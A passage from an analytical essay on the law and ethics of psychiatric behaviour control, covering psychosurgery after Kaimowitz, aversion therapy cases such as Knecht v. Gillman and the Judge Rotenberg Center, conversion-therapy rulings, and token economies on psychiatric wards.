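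The defence also produced a letter in which 13 men at Ionia refused to be subjects of the experiment. The defence argued that if these men could refuse, Doe's consent must carry some weight. The judges dismissed the letter because nobody had shown how it came to be written or whether anyone had tried to persuade the men. They could have given it more weight, because 13 refusals are good evidence that some detained men could resist the pressure. However, the refusals cannot show that a man who agreed did so freely.

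Doe's parents had signed too, although they testified that they had agreed only to the electrodes. The judges held that a parent or guardian could not consent to what the patient himself could not. Otherwise, as the law-review comment observes, doctors could use incompetent patients in experiments from which the law barred competent ones.

### Free speech and privacy of mind

The ruling on consent was enough to decide the case, but the judges added two constitutional arguments. They reasoned that if the First Amendment protects people's freedom to express ideas, it must also protect their freedom to generate them. Psychosurgery could blunt a patient's emotions, deaden his memory and limit his ability to form new ideas. The state was detaining the patient and proposing to operate on him, so it would be responsible for these effects, and it had shown no interest compelling enough to justify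 them.

The other argument concerned privacy. The US Supreme Court had recently protected married couples' use of contraception, people's right to possess obscene material at home, and a woman's choice to end a pregnancy. The Michigan judges thought that if the right to privacy protected the marital bed, it must also protect the mind, which they considered more important. They did not decide whether the surgery would also be cruel and unusual punishment.

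*The Devil's Advocate*, a short column in a journal of psychiatry and law, objects that medication, psychotherapy, schools and advertising all intrude on mental processes. It asks whether psychiatry, religion and marriage are also unconstitutional if such intrusion is. The court was considering a narrower case, in which Michigan surgeons would have destroyed brain tissue in a man held by the state. That damage would have been permanent, whereas a pupil can later reject what a teacher taught her. Still, the judges did not say how to distinguish permissible from impermissible influence on the mind in less extreme cases.

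A more serious difficulty is that the right belonged to Doe, and people can normally waive their privacy, for instance by inviting someone into their home. A patient who chooses psychotherapy likewise invites someone to influence his thoughts. Critics argued that the Constitution protects a competent person's freedom to accept such interference as well as to refuse it, and a California appeal court took a similar view in 1976. On this reading, Doe's mental privacy was a reason to make sure that his consent was genuine, but not a reason to disregard it if it was.

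### Whether confinement should settle the matter

Suppose a man detained at Ionia had been tormented by violent impulses for years, had tried every other treatment, and wanted the operation for his own sake. *Kaimowitz* would have barred him from having it while it remained experimental, however well he understood it. A man with the same condition who lived at home could still consent. The rule protected detained patients by presuming that none of them could choose, and many lawyers thought this presumption failed to respect them.

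The comment *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* criticizes the judges' reasoning about competence in particular. It notes that there was no evidence that Doe couldn't understand the proposal, and that the study's own criteria required him to understand it fully. Confinement may make a man afraid to refuse, which bears on whether his consent is voluntary, but he may still understand the risks. The comment also objects that if too little was known about the operation for Doe to consent, no one else could consent either, yet the judges declined to rule the operation illegal in general.

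Doe's lawyers had offered an answer to this second problem. They argued that the operation's unknown risks put it near the limit of what anyone may consent to, and that Doe, being confined, was near the limit of who can consent freely. Either doubt alone might be tolerable, they said, but both together were too much. This argument explains the decision better than the judges' claim that knowing consent was impossible. It also fits the judges' statement that detained patients might be able to consent if the surgery became an accepted treatment and suitable review was in place.

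Judging each patient separately would be fairer only if somebody could tell a free choice from an attempt to please the doctors. The Lafayette Clinic had tried to tell the difference. Its human rights committee questioned Doe about the connection between surgery and release and approved his consent. But Rodin had created the committee to review his own project. Its failure is a good reason not to trust reviewers whom the researcher picks, and a weaker reason not to let independent reviewers decide.

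### The National Commission's evidence

A year after the decision, Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research and asked it, among other things, whether anyone should perform psychosurgery. The Commission held hearings, paid for a literature survey, and arranged for independent teams to examine patients. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the Commission's report in May 1977.

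Psychosurgery turned out to be rare. John Donnelly, a psychiatrist, sent questionnaires to 1,901 American neurosurgeons for the American Psychiatric Association, and 1,428 replied. They reported an average of 324 operations a year between 1971 and 1973, or about 414 after adjusting for the surgeons who didn't reply. Donnelly told the Commission that the figure was about 500. British surgeons operated at twice the American rate relative to population. Four surgeons performed 48 per cent of the American operations in 1973, while many others did about one a year, which raised doubts about whether they could keep up their skill.

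The published research on psychosurgery was poor. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein examined 152 articles that reported results from around the world. Of these, 82 contained no objective test of the patients, and another 16 gave only an IQ score. He rated the articles' scientific design from 1 (best) to 6 (description with no comparison group), and nearly 90 per cent of the American articles scored 4 or worse. At most about 27 per cent of the American surgeons who did these operations published their results.

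The Commission therefore relied heavily on two new studies with a total of 61 patients. Hans-Lukas Teuber and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 34 people who had undergone cingulotomy, in which a surgeon makes small lesions in the cingulate region, a part of the brain involved in emotion. One surgeon had operated on all 34, and the team saw 18 of them both before and after surgery. Nine of the 11 patients treated for persistent pain got complete or nearly complete relief, and five of the seven with depression got at least partial relief. Results were mixed for the other 16, who had obsessions or other psychiatric disorders, but they still thought well of their surgeon.

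Allan Mirsky, Maressa Orzack and their team at Boston University examined 27 patients of three other surgeons, who had used several kinds of operation. Fourteen had very favourable results and would have chosen surgery again in similar circumstances. Another seven had improved moderately, so 21 patients (78 per cent) had improved in total. The team saw these patients only after surgery and compared them with just eight people who had similar illnesses but no operation.

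Neither study found the general damage that lobotomy had caused. Teuber's patients did no worse after surgery on tests of intelligence, memory and attention, except that they had trouble learning a maze by touch, which usually faded. Eighteen of them had jobs after surgery, up from 15 before. Mirsky's patients had more trouble than the comparison group in switching rules when sorting cards, a task that depends on the frontal lobes. Across both studies, three people with no history of seizures had them after surgery, and one needed continuing medication. The Commission's statement that no patient suffered significant impairment from the surgery was therefore a little too reassuring.

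It was also hard to tell how much the surgery itself had helped. Teuber noted that the surgeon's continuing attention to his patients, and their devotion to him, might have contributed a good deal. Many patients had been ill for years and had received repeated electroshock and drug treatment, which made the effects of an operation difficult to isolate. The surgeons had volunteered to take part, and the teams could see only patients who agreed. These findings show that psychosurgery is not always useless or ruinous, but they can't establish how often it works.

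### What the Commission recommended

The Commission concluded that some operations might have therapeutic value but that none had yet become accepted practice. It therefore recommended allowing psychosurgery, but only after outside review and only to treat the individual patient's disorder. It wanted to prohibit psychosurgery for social control or for the convenience of an institution.

Every patient would need approval from an institutional review board, or IRB, a committee of the kind that approves research on people before it starts. The board would check that the surgeon was competent, that the operation suited the patient, that someone would test the patient before and after, and that the patient had given informed consent. It could hold a hearing or send an outsider to observe the consent discussion. The Commission added further safeguards for patients who might find it harder to choose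 freely:

| Patient | Approval needed | Whose agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adult outside an institution, able to consent | IRB | The patient's |
| Adult living voluntarily in a mental institution, able to consent | IRB and a national psychosurgery advisory board | The patient's |
| Prisoner, involuntarily committed patient, adult with a guardian, or adult unable to consent | IRB, national advisory board and a court | The patient's, or a guardian's if the patient cannot consent and does not object |
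| Child | IRB, national advisory board and a court | Both parents' if available, or a guardian's; a mature child can refuse |

The advisory board would have to find that the operation had "demonstrable benefit" for the patient's disorder, based if possible on results in people outside institutions. For children, it would need good reason to believe the operation would help, and the Commission had seen no data that supported operating on children at the time. Prisoners and involuntarily committed patients would have their review and surgery somewhere administratively separate from the place that confined them, and nobody could offer them parole or release in exchange for agreeing. No surgeon could operate over an adult's objection, even if a court had declared the patient incompetent and a guardian had consented.

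The Commission openly departed from *Kaimowitz* here. It agreed with the judges that institutions can weaken people's ability to choose, but thought it unfair to deny them a possibly helpful treatment because of a presumption they had no chance to rebut. It also had different evidence. The Michigan judges had heard that amygdala surgery was dangerous and had no proven benefit, whereas the Commission had seen fairly good results from other operations.

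The argument from fairness applies to any treatment that might help a confined patient. The argument from evidence is much narrower, because the fact that people felt better after surgery for pain or depression is little evidence of how surgery on the amygdala would affect a violent man. The Commission's scheme partly addressed this by requiring the advisory board to assess each operation for each disorder. Under these rules, the Lafayette Clinic would have had to persuade that board, an independent IRB and a court, and it is hard to see how its proposal could have passed.

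### King's dissent and Annas's criticism

Patricia King, a law professor and member of the Commission, agreed that a complete ban would be wrong but thought that patients living voluntarily in mental institutions needed a court's approval too. The Commission had assumed, without supporting data, that they differed in some important way from involuntary patients. King pointed out that some people might "agree" to enter a hospital as part of a bargain to reduce criminal charges. The pressures of institutional life could also affect someone who had chosen to be there. She called it "outrageous" to leave an IRB to decide whether such a patient could consent. King also abstained on a recommendation encouraging the department to support research on psychosurgery, because readers might take it as a stronger endorsement than the Commission intended.

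In a 1977 editorial, *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, the health lawyer George Annas argued that the favourable findings depended on how the Commission had defined its subject. Congress had asked about operations on normal brain tissue to change behaviour or emotions, and about operations on diseased tissue whose "sole" object was to do the same. The Commission changed "sole" to "primary" and also counted surgery that relieves a patient's emotional response to pain without changing the sensation. Annas considered surgery for pain generally uncontroversial and thought including it made the rest look better. Without the 15 pain patients, 11 of whom he counted as successes, the success rate fell from just over half to about 43 per cent.

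The Commission's definition is defensible because such surgery, like lobotomy for pain, changes what patients want, and so seems to belong in a study of psychosurgery. But Annas was right that results for pain should not count as evidence about obsessions or violence. He also proposed counting an operation as a failure if the patient later had another, which cut the success rate below 30 per cent, lower than the rate at which patients improve after sham surgery. This figure is less secure because it depends on all 20 patients who had repeat operations being in the group without pain, whereas the Commission reported 20 among all 61 patients. Some of the 20 may also have done well in the end.

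Annas also feared what would happen if psychosurgery proved safe and effective. He argued that surgery that "works" endangers society more than surgery that does not, because officials would be tempted to use it on prisoners, dissidents and others whose behaviour they disliked. Better evidence that an operation changes behaviour cannot answer this worry, because the worry is about who chooses the change and why. Casey (2015) takes a similar view of the whole controversy in *The Surgical Elimination of Violence*, arguing that it was impossible to resolve because critics were asking what ends science should serve while officials trusted standards and procedures.

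### The decision of 1978

Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, responded in November 1978. The department's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) praised the Commission's work but said that the department had no clear authority over private medicine, where almost all psychosurgery took place. Califano decided not to ask Congress for that authority. He said that the operation was uncommon, had positive results and rarely had bad side effects. Two small studies of four surgeons' patients could not establish all of this.

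He planned instead to help the leading professional organisations form a Joint Committee on Psychosurgery. The committee would write guidelines, collect results and set standards for local panels, which would review each operation and the patient's consent. Surgeons would be free to ignore the guidelines, but the department expected them to comply because of professional standards, pressure from colleagues and the risk of malpractice suits.

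Califano planned binding regulations for surgery in federal health programmes, stricter than the Commission's recommendations. They would ban psychosurgery on prisoners, children, involuntarily confined mental patients, legally incompetent patients and anyone whom the attending doctor judged unable to consent. The ban was closer to the *Kaimowitz* ruling than to the Commission's position, although the department could lift it if the evidence or the methods of checking consent improved. It would have had little immediate effect, since the Public Health Service did not perform or support any psychosurgery, and Medicare and Medicaid paid for few operations, if any. A private surgeon with a confined patient would face only the voluntary guidelines and any state law.

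When Califano approved both measures, the department still had to draft the regulations and publish them as a proposal, and the professional organisations still had to set up the committee. The department said it might ask Congress for legislation if voluntary control proved ineffective.

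## Aversion therapy

In aversion therapy, a therapist tries to make an unwanted desire or habit unappealing by pairing it with nausea, pain or fear. The treatment leaves the patient's brain intact. By the 1960s, doctors were using it on heavy drinkers, homosexual men, and people in prisons and secure hospitals. Some patients had asked for it, while others received it for breaking a ward rule.

### How a session works

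The therapist first chooses a cue for the desire, which for a drinker is usually the smell and taste of his favourite drink and for a homosexual man was often a photograph of a man. The therapist then presents the cue just as the patient begins to feel either an electric shock to the arm or leg or nausea from an injected drug. Nausea is harder to time, because the drug takes minutes to work and the patient has to be given the drink before he starts vomiting.

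The therapist repeats the pairing, often over several days. In theory, after enough repetitions, the cue or act should produce a revulsion like the one the drug or shock produced (Porac, 1975, *Aversion Therapy as Cruel and Unusual Punishment*). To test this, the therapist presents the cue alone and may ask the patient how much he wants the drink, see whether he will swallow it, or measure a bodily response. Conditioned reactions can fade, so a good result on the last day is weak evidence that the aversion will last through the following year. Some clinics therefore bring patients back for booster sessions.

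Psychologists have argued over whether aversion therapy removes a desire or only teaches the patient to fear or hide it. A patient who refuses whisky in a test may still want it but dread being sick, or he may have worked out what his doctor hopes to see. Cunningham (1974), in *Aversion Therapy and the Involuntarily Confined*, describes a proposal to condition bank robbers until the sight of a bank made them want to vomit. A robber treated this way would still want other people's money and might rob someone else instead. The method is more likely to remove the desire for drink, because the taste it spoils is part of what the drinker wants.

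### Homosexual men as patients

In her 2026 dissent in *Chiles v. Salazar*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson of the US Supreme Court listed some of the older methods for changing sexual orientation (edited version in Barnett and Blackman, 2026). Therapists made patients vomit, paralysed them, gave them severe electric shocks, or told them to snap an elastic band against the wrist whenever they had a forbidden thought.

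In Manchester in the 1960s, the psychologist Philip Feldman and the psychiatrist Malcolm MacCulloch used electric shocks. A patient looked at a picture of a man and could remove it by pressing a switch. If he left it up for more than about eight seconds, he received a shock. When he removed it, a picture of a woman sometimes appeared, so that he would associate women with relief. Feldman and MacCulloch reported that more than half of their first 43 patients had improved, but they relied heavily on what the patients told them.

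Nathaniel McConaghy, a psychiatrist in Sydney, wanted a measure that did not depend on the patient's word. In his first trial, he randomly assigned 40 men to treatment with either apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, or electric shocks. Before and after treatment, he showed them film of nude men and women while an instrument recorded changes in penile volume. He also asked about their desires and sexual behaviour, and many said their homosexual feelings had weakened.

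A later trial, which McConaghy ran with Robert Barr, cast doubt on the usual explanation. Some of the men received the shock before they saw the picture of a man instead of after it. Conditioning theory predicts that this reversed order should have little effect, yet these men did about as well as the others, so the pairing probably did not cause whatever change occurred. McConaghy came to believe that aversion therapy did not alter a man's sexual orientation, though he still thought it helped some men control urges they felt as compulsive. That would benefit a man who wanted such control, but it would not remove the desire. Men who had gone to hospital hoping to change also had reasons to say they had changed even if they had not.

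Max Ford McBride gave electric shocks to male students at Brigham Young University, a Mormon institution in Utah, while they looked at pictures of nude men. The experiment was for a doctoral thesis he completed in 1976. One of the students, John Cameron, later wrote a play about the experiment and said that it had not changed his attractions.

The British researchers Glenn Smith, Annie Bartlett and Michael King interviewed 29 former patients for a 2004 study. Most had been unhappy about their attraction to their own sex and had sought help, often because of what their families or the newspapers said about homosexuality. Some took a portable shock box home to use while they fantasised. The researchers concluded that the treatments had done lasting harm. The interviews show that a patient could seek out the treatment and still feel damaged by it decades later, but not how common such harm was,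 because people hurt by treatment may have been more willing to come forward.

### Consent under threat and under shame

Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967, and in New South Wales, where McConaghy worked, until 1984. Some British defendants accepted treatment to avoid prison. Billy Clegg-Hill, an army officer arrested in 1962, died in a military hospital after doctors gave him apomorphine to try to cure his homosexuality. A man in his position who refused treatment faced punishment for the desire the doctors proposed to remove.

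Most patients faced no such bargain. A man who feared losing his job and family might sincerely want to stop wanting men, and he could understand what the treatment involved. His doctors could say that they were respecting his higher-order preference, and that turning him away would leave him miserable for the sake of someone else's principles. The psychologist Gerald Davison rejected this defence in 1974. He argued that therapists should stop offering to change homosexuality, even to people who asked, because offering a cure helped persuade patients that they were ill.

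A drawback of Davison's argument is that following it means overriding the stated wish of a competent adult. The argument is strongest when the suffering comes from other people's reactions to the desire. Heavy drinking will ruin a man's liver whatever other people think of it, but a homosexual man's reasons for seeking treatment could disappear if the law and his family changed. His consent may be real, but a doctor who treats him helps to enforce the pressure that led him to seek treatment.

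### Drinkers who volunteer

The Seattle hospital whose patients Elkins and colleagues followed has used induced vomiting to treat alcoholism since the 1930s. Its doctors Frederick Lemere and Walter Voegtlin reported in 1950 on more than 4,000 patients. About 60 per cent had stayed sober for at least a year, but only 23 per cent for ten years or more. In 1991 doctors connected with the hospital matched 249 of its patients with similar people who had received other inpatient treatment. After 12 months, 79 per cent of the hospital's patients were abstinent, against 67 per cent of the comparison group.

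Matching is better than having no comparison, but people who volunteer to vomit for several days may still be unusually determined to stop drinking. The results make a modest benefit plausible, but they matter less to legitimacy than the terms on which a patient now enters treatment. He chooses the goal and knows about the drug. An employer or a wife may have pushed him into the hospital, but he can leave when he wants. If he later decides that he would rather drink, he can probably overcome the disgust by drinking.

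### Injections for breaking ward rules

The Iowa Security Medical Facility held people whom courts, jails and other state institutions had sent for psychiatric examination or treatment. Staff gave certain inmates a set of rules and injected them with apomorphine when they broke one. Offences included staying in bed, swearing, lying, talking and giving away cigarettes. The inmates' lawyers, in a brief that Cunningham cites, also listed smirking and not playing in a softball game, and counted more than 700 injections in three years.

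*Knecht v. Gillman* (1973), a decision of the federal appeals court for the 8th Circuit, describes the procedure. A nurse gave the injection in a room that contained only a toilet, and staff then made the man exercise. He began to vomit within about 15 minutes and continued for 15 minutes to an hour. The nurse often acted on a report from other inmates, without a doctor's specific authorisation, and neither she nor any doctor needed to have seen the offence.

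The facility described this as treatment based on Pavlovian conditioning, but it was badly designed for that. The theory requires the punishment to accompany the act, so that even starting it comes to feel unpleasant. A man who swore at breakfast and vomited much later, after somebody had informed on him, would more easily learn to be careful about who was listening than to dislike swearing.

Two inmates, Gary Knecht and Ronald Stevenson, sued. According to their lawyers, one of them had received several injections without consenting. The other had signed a form, but he had only an eighth-grade education and testified that he had not understood it. Once a man had signed, the staff did not let him withdraw. Steven Fox of the University of Iowa testified that practitioners claimed success in only 20 to 50 per cent of cases. He thought the injections were worse than a controlled beating because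 nobody could stop the drug's effect once it had been injected. A doctor at the facility, Loeffelholz, claimed a success rate of 50 to 60 per cent and compared the drug's physical effects, apart from the nausea, to those of aspirin.

The trial court dismissed the case, and the appeals court reversed it. The judges said that calling something treatment did not exempt it from the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Making a man vomit for 15 minutes over a minor breach of the rules was cruel and unusual unless he had knowingly and intelligently consented. But the judges did not ban the drug. They allowed the facility to go on using it under these conditions:

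- The inmate had to consent in writing, on a form that set out the nature, purpose, risks and effects of the treatment and his right to stop. A doctor had to certify that he had read and understood the form and was competent to agree.
- He could withdraw at any time. If he told any member of staff that he wanted to, they had to give him a form to sign at once.
- A doctor had to authorise each injection separately, and only when a member of the professional staff had personally seen the behaviour. Reports from other inmates were not enough.

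The right to withdraw was probably the inmates' most important protection, because it let them refuse further injections once they knew what the vomiting was like. They could not have known this when they signed a form before the first injection. Porac points out that Iowa law already let prisoners who volunteered for medical research withdraw at any time, so the facility had been giving its patients less protection than research subjects.

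Porac's main criticism is that the judges never asked whether a confined person could consent freely. A Michigan court had ruled in *Kaimowitz* that same year that detained patients could not consent to experimental brain surgery. Like those patients, the Iowa inmates depended on the staff for privileges and perhaps for release, and the drug was also unproven. Porac adds that a therapist whose career might benefit from the treatment was a poor judge of whether a patient had agreed to it. The conditions did not require the certifying doctor to come from outside.

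The two rulings are easier to reconcile than this criticism suggests. A surgeon cannot restore destroyed tissue, but an inmate who regrets an injection can refuse the next one. This right to withdraw makes it less dangerous to accept doubtful consent at the start, but only if the inmate loses nothing by refusing, and the judges did not say how anyone would ensure that.

### A paralysing drug at Vacaville

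Staff at the California Medical Facility at Vacaville used a more frightening drug, succinylcholine (sold as Anectine), a muscle relaxant for anaesthetised patients. It almost completely paralyses someone who is awake and stops their breathing, but they can still hear. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1971), a student newspaper report, said that the paralysis lasted about 60 seconds, during which the therapist talked to the prisoner about his violent impulses. Cunningham adds that therapists also urged prisoners to take responsibility and socialise constructively, in what one medical article called a "confident, authoritarian manner". People who had been given the drug said it felt like suffocating or drowning.

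A man who believes he is dying cannot weigh advice, question it or walk away. Even if the advice given during the paralysis was good, offering him reasons at that moment does little to engage his judgement.

James Mackey, a prisoner at Folsom, agreed to go to Vacaville in 1967 for shock treatment. He later alleged that staff had given him succinylcholine without his consent and that he still had nightmares from which he woke unable to breathe. A district court dismissed his complaint, treating it as a medical malpractice claim. The 9th Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in *Mackey v. Procunier* (1973). The judges said that Mackey's claims, if proved, might raise serious constitutional questions about cruel and unusual punishment or "impermissible tinkering with the mental processes". On the second question, they cited some of the privacy decisions that the Michigan judges relied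 on in *Kaimowitz*.

One judge dissented because he concluded from the record that Mackey had consented. The majority did not settle that question and sent the case back to find out what had happened. Cunningham wrote that the record indicated Vacaville was experimenting on prisoners without consent, but the judges had only repeated an assertion by Mackey's lawyers. *Mackey* is therefore weaker authority than *Knecht*. It is still notable for treating interference with a prisoner's mind as a possible wrong in itself, separate from the pain. It also shows why consent has to cover the particular method, since Mackey had agreed to one frightening treatment and said he had received another.

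### Electric shock at the Judge Rotenberg Center

One American institution, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, still uses electric skin shock to control behaviour. It cares for people with autism, intellectual disabilities and severe behavioural problems. Some wear a device called a graduated electronic decelerator, which shocks them through electrodes on the skin when they injure themselves, attack others or do something else that staff want to stop. PureSource News reported in 2026 that 54 of the centre's 347 residents were receiving some form of shock treatment.

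The centre calls the device a last resort for people who might otherwise suffer severe injury or die. Its executive director, Glenda Crookes, accepts that a two-second shock is painful, but says staff must get approval from the resident's family and a judge before using the device. If a man is blinding himself by hitting his head and nothing else has stopped him, his family could reasonably consider brief pain the lesser harm.

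The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, argues that the shocks offer too little benefit to justify the danger. It called the evidence that they work "weak", according to Axios' *Court overturns FDA ban on school's use of electric shock devices* (2021). An FDA official cited harms including burns, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. Shain Neumeier, a lawyer who has represented former residents, objects that many residents cannot consent and compares the method to training a dog.

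The FDA has been trying to end the practice for a decade. It proposed a ban in 2016 and issued one in March 2020 (FDA, *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior*, 2020). Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs point out in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022) that the FDA had banned only two kinds of device before, and never for one particular use. Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021) reports that a federal appeals court overturned the ban because it left the devices legal for other uses. The court held that by choosing which conditions doctors could treat with the devices, the FDA was regulating the practice of medicine, which it had no power to do. The court did not rule on whether the shocks were safe or right.

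Congress then changed the law so that the FDA could ban a device for one particular use, and the agency proposed a new ban in March 2024. It expected to issue a final rule in May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026). The month ended without a decision, according to JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*, and residents could still receive shocks.

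According to the federal Administration for Community Living, the proposed rule would not cover aversive devices for quitting smoking. This exception makes some sense, because a smoker who shocks himself has chosen to lose the habit and can take the device off. A resident of the centre may have chosen neither the aim nor the method, and somebody else controls the shock. A judge's approval is a stronger outside check than the Iowa inmates had, but a judge can only estimate what a resident would want. If the resident learns to fear the shock and still feels the urge to hit himself, he may be safer but more frightened than before.

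### Conversion therapy by talk

Therapists who try to change sexual orientation now mostly do so by talking. In 2019, Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" with minors, which covered any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to reduce same-sex attraction. The law expressly allowed counsellors to support a client's exploration of identity or a gender transition.

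Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the law. She said in her complaint that she used no drugs, physical methods or coercion, and that she set no goals in advance. She wanted to help both the clients who were content with their sexuality and those who wanted to reduce unwanted attractions. She did not object to a ban on what she called "long-abandoned, aversive" physical methods.

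In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the counsellor by eight votes to one. *Chiles v. Salazar* holds that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, restricted speech according to its viewpoint. She could tell a gay boy that she would help him accept himself, but not that she would help him change. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. Few laws survive that test, which requires a state to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

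Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, rejected Colorado's argument that it was regulating a treatment that happened to consist of words. He also distrusted professional consensus as a limit on what counsellors may say, because psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder. Colorado's reasoning would have allowed a state at that time to forbid counsellors to affirm gay clients. Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result but thought a law that restricted counsellors' speech without favouring one side would raise a harder question.

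Jackson, the only dissenter, replied that medical standards always favour some views over others. A state may forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less without anyone calling it censorship. Chiles remained free to defend conversion therapy in public or to her clients, and lost only the right to practise it on children. Jackson considered the treatment ineffective and harmful, citing former patients who said they learned shame and self-hatred from it. She added that legislators could change the law if medical opinion changed.

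Gorsuch's example is a serious warning, because many of the doctors who gave shocks to homosexual men were following the respectable opinion of their day. But Jackson is right that a harmful treatment can consist entirely of speech. It is easier for a client to disagree with talk than to resist nausea or paralysis, and an adult can argue with a counsellor or stop going. A 14-year-old whose parents chose the counsellor is less free to do either, and shame can make him report a change that has not happened. The majority wrote of "consenting clients", but it was deciding what the government may forbid, and a counsellor can wrong a client with speech that the Constitution protects.

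Before the ruling, 26 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia banned conversion therapy by health-care providers, usually only for minors, according to Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Michigan has since agreed to stop enforcing its ban (Pluta, *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*, 2026), and a judge has partly revived a therapist's challenge in Washington State. Colorado's rewritten law, effective from July 2026, targets practices that steer a minor towards a predetermined sexual orientation or gender identity, or that try to eliminate attraction to a sex or gender. On its face, the first part would apply to any counsellor who had decided in advance that a child should, or should not, be gay.

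## Token economies in psychiatric wards

In the 1960s, while some institutions were using nausea and electric shocks to stop behaviour they disliked, others began rewarding patients for behaviour they wanted to encourage. In a token economy, patients earn tokens for activities such as washing or working, and spend them on goods and privileges. The method caused no pain and cost little, and ward attendants could run it. But tokens motivate patients only if they lack the things tokens can buy, and the hospital largely controls what patients can have without them.

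### The ward at Anna State Hospital

*The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics* (1965) describes one of the first token economies, which Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin ran on a women's ward at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. The patients had long-standing psychoses and had grown apathetic and dependent after years in institutions. Ayllon and Azrin gave them tokens for bathing, brushing their teeth and making their beds, and for jobs in places such as the kitchen and the laundry.

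Ayllon and Azrin watched what the women did when left to themselves to find out what they would work for. They were applying the psychologist David Premack's principle that people will do something they seldom do in order to do something they often do. *Of Rights and Reinforcers* (Wexler, 1974) describes the results. Some patients hoarded things under their mattresses, so the ward began charging tokens for the key to a locked cabinet. Others hid in corners for privacy, and could now pay for a portable screen or a bedroom with a door. Tokens also bought walks, religious services, writing paper, television and appointments with the psychologist. A film on the ward cost one token and an escorted trip into town cost 100.

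Ayllon and Azrin defined each task by something an attendant could see, such as a made bed, and fixed a time and place for it. Attendants wrote down the tokens each patient earned and what she spent them on. These records were far better than those of the lobotomy wards, where "improved" could mean almost anything. But they tracked behavior the staff had chosen to reward, so a patient who washed and worked but remained miserable would have looked like a success.

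### Stopping and restoring the rewards

Ayllon and Azrin tested the tokens in six experiments. In one, 44 patients did a total of about 45 hours of ward work a day while they earned tokens for it. The staff then gave them the tokens whether they worked or not, and over the next 20 days the total fell to about one hour a day. When the patients again had to work for their tokens, the total returned to about 45 hours almost at once. The patients had tokens to spend throughout, so the need to earn them kept the patients working.

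In another experiment, the staff stopped paying patients for a job they had chosen and offered them tokens for one they liked less. Nearly all of them switched. One woman, who may have been psychotic, reasoned about her wages as any employee might, explaining that she could not work in the laundry for nothing because she had her rent to pay.

Eight of the 44 patients did not respond to the programme at all. They did little except eat and sleep, and Ayllon and Azrin suggested that future programmes might have to control access to food and beds to motivate such people.

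### Did tokens get people out of hospital?

The Anna experiments showed that tokens could get patients to work on a ward, but this is of limited use to patients who hope to leave. In *Psychosocial Treatment of Chronic Mental Patients* (1977), Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz examined whether a token economy could help patients leave. They divided 84 severely ill patients, who had spent an average of about 17 years in Illinois state hospitals, into three matched groups of 28. One group entered a token economy that also taught social and practical skills step by step. Another joined a therapeutic community, where patients helped to run the ward and the staff relied on group meetings and high expectations. The third received ordinary hospital care.

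The same staff worked in both new programmes and gave patients equally full days, so neither programme could do better than the other just because its nurses were kinder or gave more attention. Over about four and a half years, Paul and Lentz admitted new patients to replace those who left. Including these replacements, 97.5 per cent of patients in the token economy went home or to a community placement and stayed out of hospital for at least 90 days, compared with 71 per cent from the therapeutic community and 45 per cent from ordinary care.

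This is much stronger evidence than anyone had for lobotomy, but it comes from one research team and a few dozen patients in each group. Most of those discharged went to supervised homes, and only three of the original 28 token patients came to live independently. Paul and Lentz tested the tokens and the teaching as a package, so we cannot tell from their results how much the tokens contributed. They also did not compare the programme with and without token charges for basic comforts, which would have helped to settle the main ethical dispute about token economies.

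### Charging for beds and meals

Several hospitals took up the suggestion about food and beds. At Patton State Hospital in California, new patients slept in a dormitory without curtains or bedspreads and ate at a crowded table with only a large spoon. They could not wear their own clothes. A meal cost one token, and so did permission to go to bed. A technician at the hospital wrote in a nursing journal that patients found it easy to earn enough for "bare subsistence". Some patients told the nurses that the state had a duty to feed them and that it was illegal to keep them out of the dining room.

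Token economies also spread to people who were not apathetic. Richmond State Hospital in Indiana had usually moved its alcoholic patients to an open ward, with all available privileges, after about a week. Under its token economy, they had to buy their room and board and work their way up through two closed wards. Prisons adopted the method too, for example in a federal programme called START, which Azrin later assessed as an expert for a court.

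A token can be an offer or a threat, depending on what a patient has if she refuses to earn it. A patient who will get dinner anyway can treat a token for making her bed as a small wage. If she cannot eat without the token, the hospital is withholding something it owes her, even if it calls the meal a reward. She also cannot simply go to another hospital.

### *Wyatt v. Stickney*

In 1970 lawyers sued Alabama on behalf of patients confined at Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa. Federal district judge Frank Johnson held that people confined for treatment had a constitutional right to receive it. He found that Bryce was overcrowded, gave patients no privacy, and had them do unpaid work that did nothing for their health. After hearing from leading mental health experts, he set minimum standards for Bryce and a second hospital in *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972).

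Johnson required the hospitals to give every patient a comfortable bed, a locker or closet, a chair and a bedside table, with screens or curtains for privacy. Patients had a right to an adequate diet, their own clothes, religious worship, and regular exercise and time outdoors. The hospitals could not make anyone do maintenance work, or make privileges or release depend on it. Patients could volunteer for such work at the minimum wage, and staff could still require them to make their own beds or do genuinely therapeutic tasks. Johnson also appointed a human rights committee for each hospital to review all its research proposals and rehabilitation programmes, and told the state that a lack of money would not excuse noncompliance.

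Johnson did not discuss token economies, and neither hospital seems to have had one, but his list included much of what Anna and Patton had been selling for tokens. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1974.

### Wexler and the behaviourists

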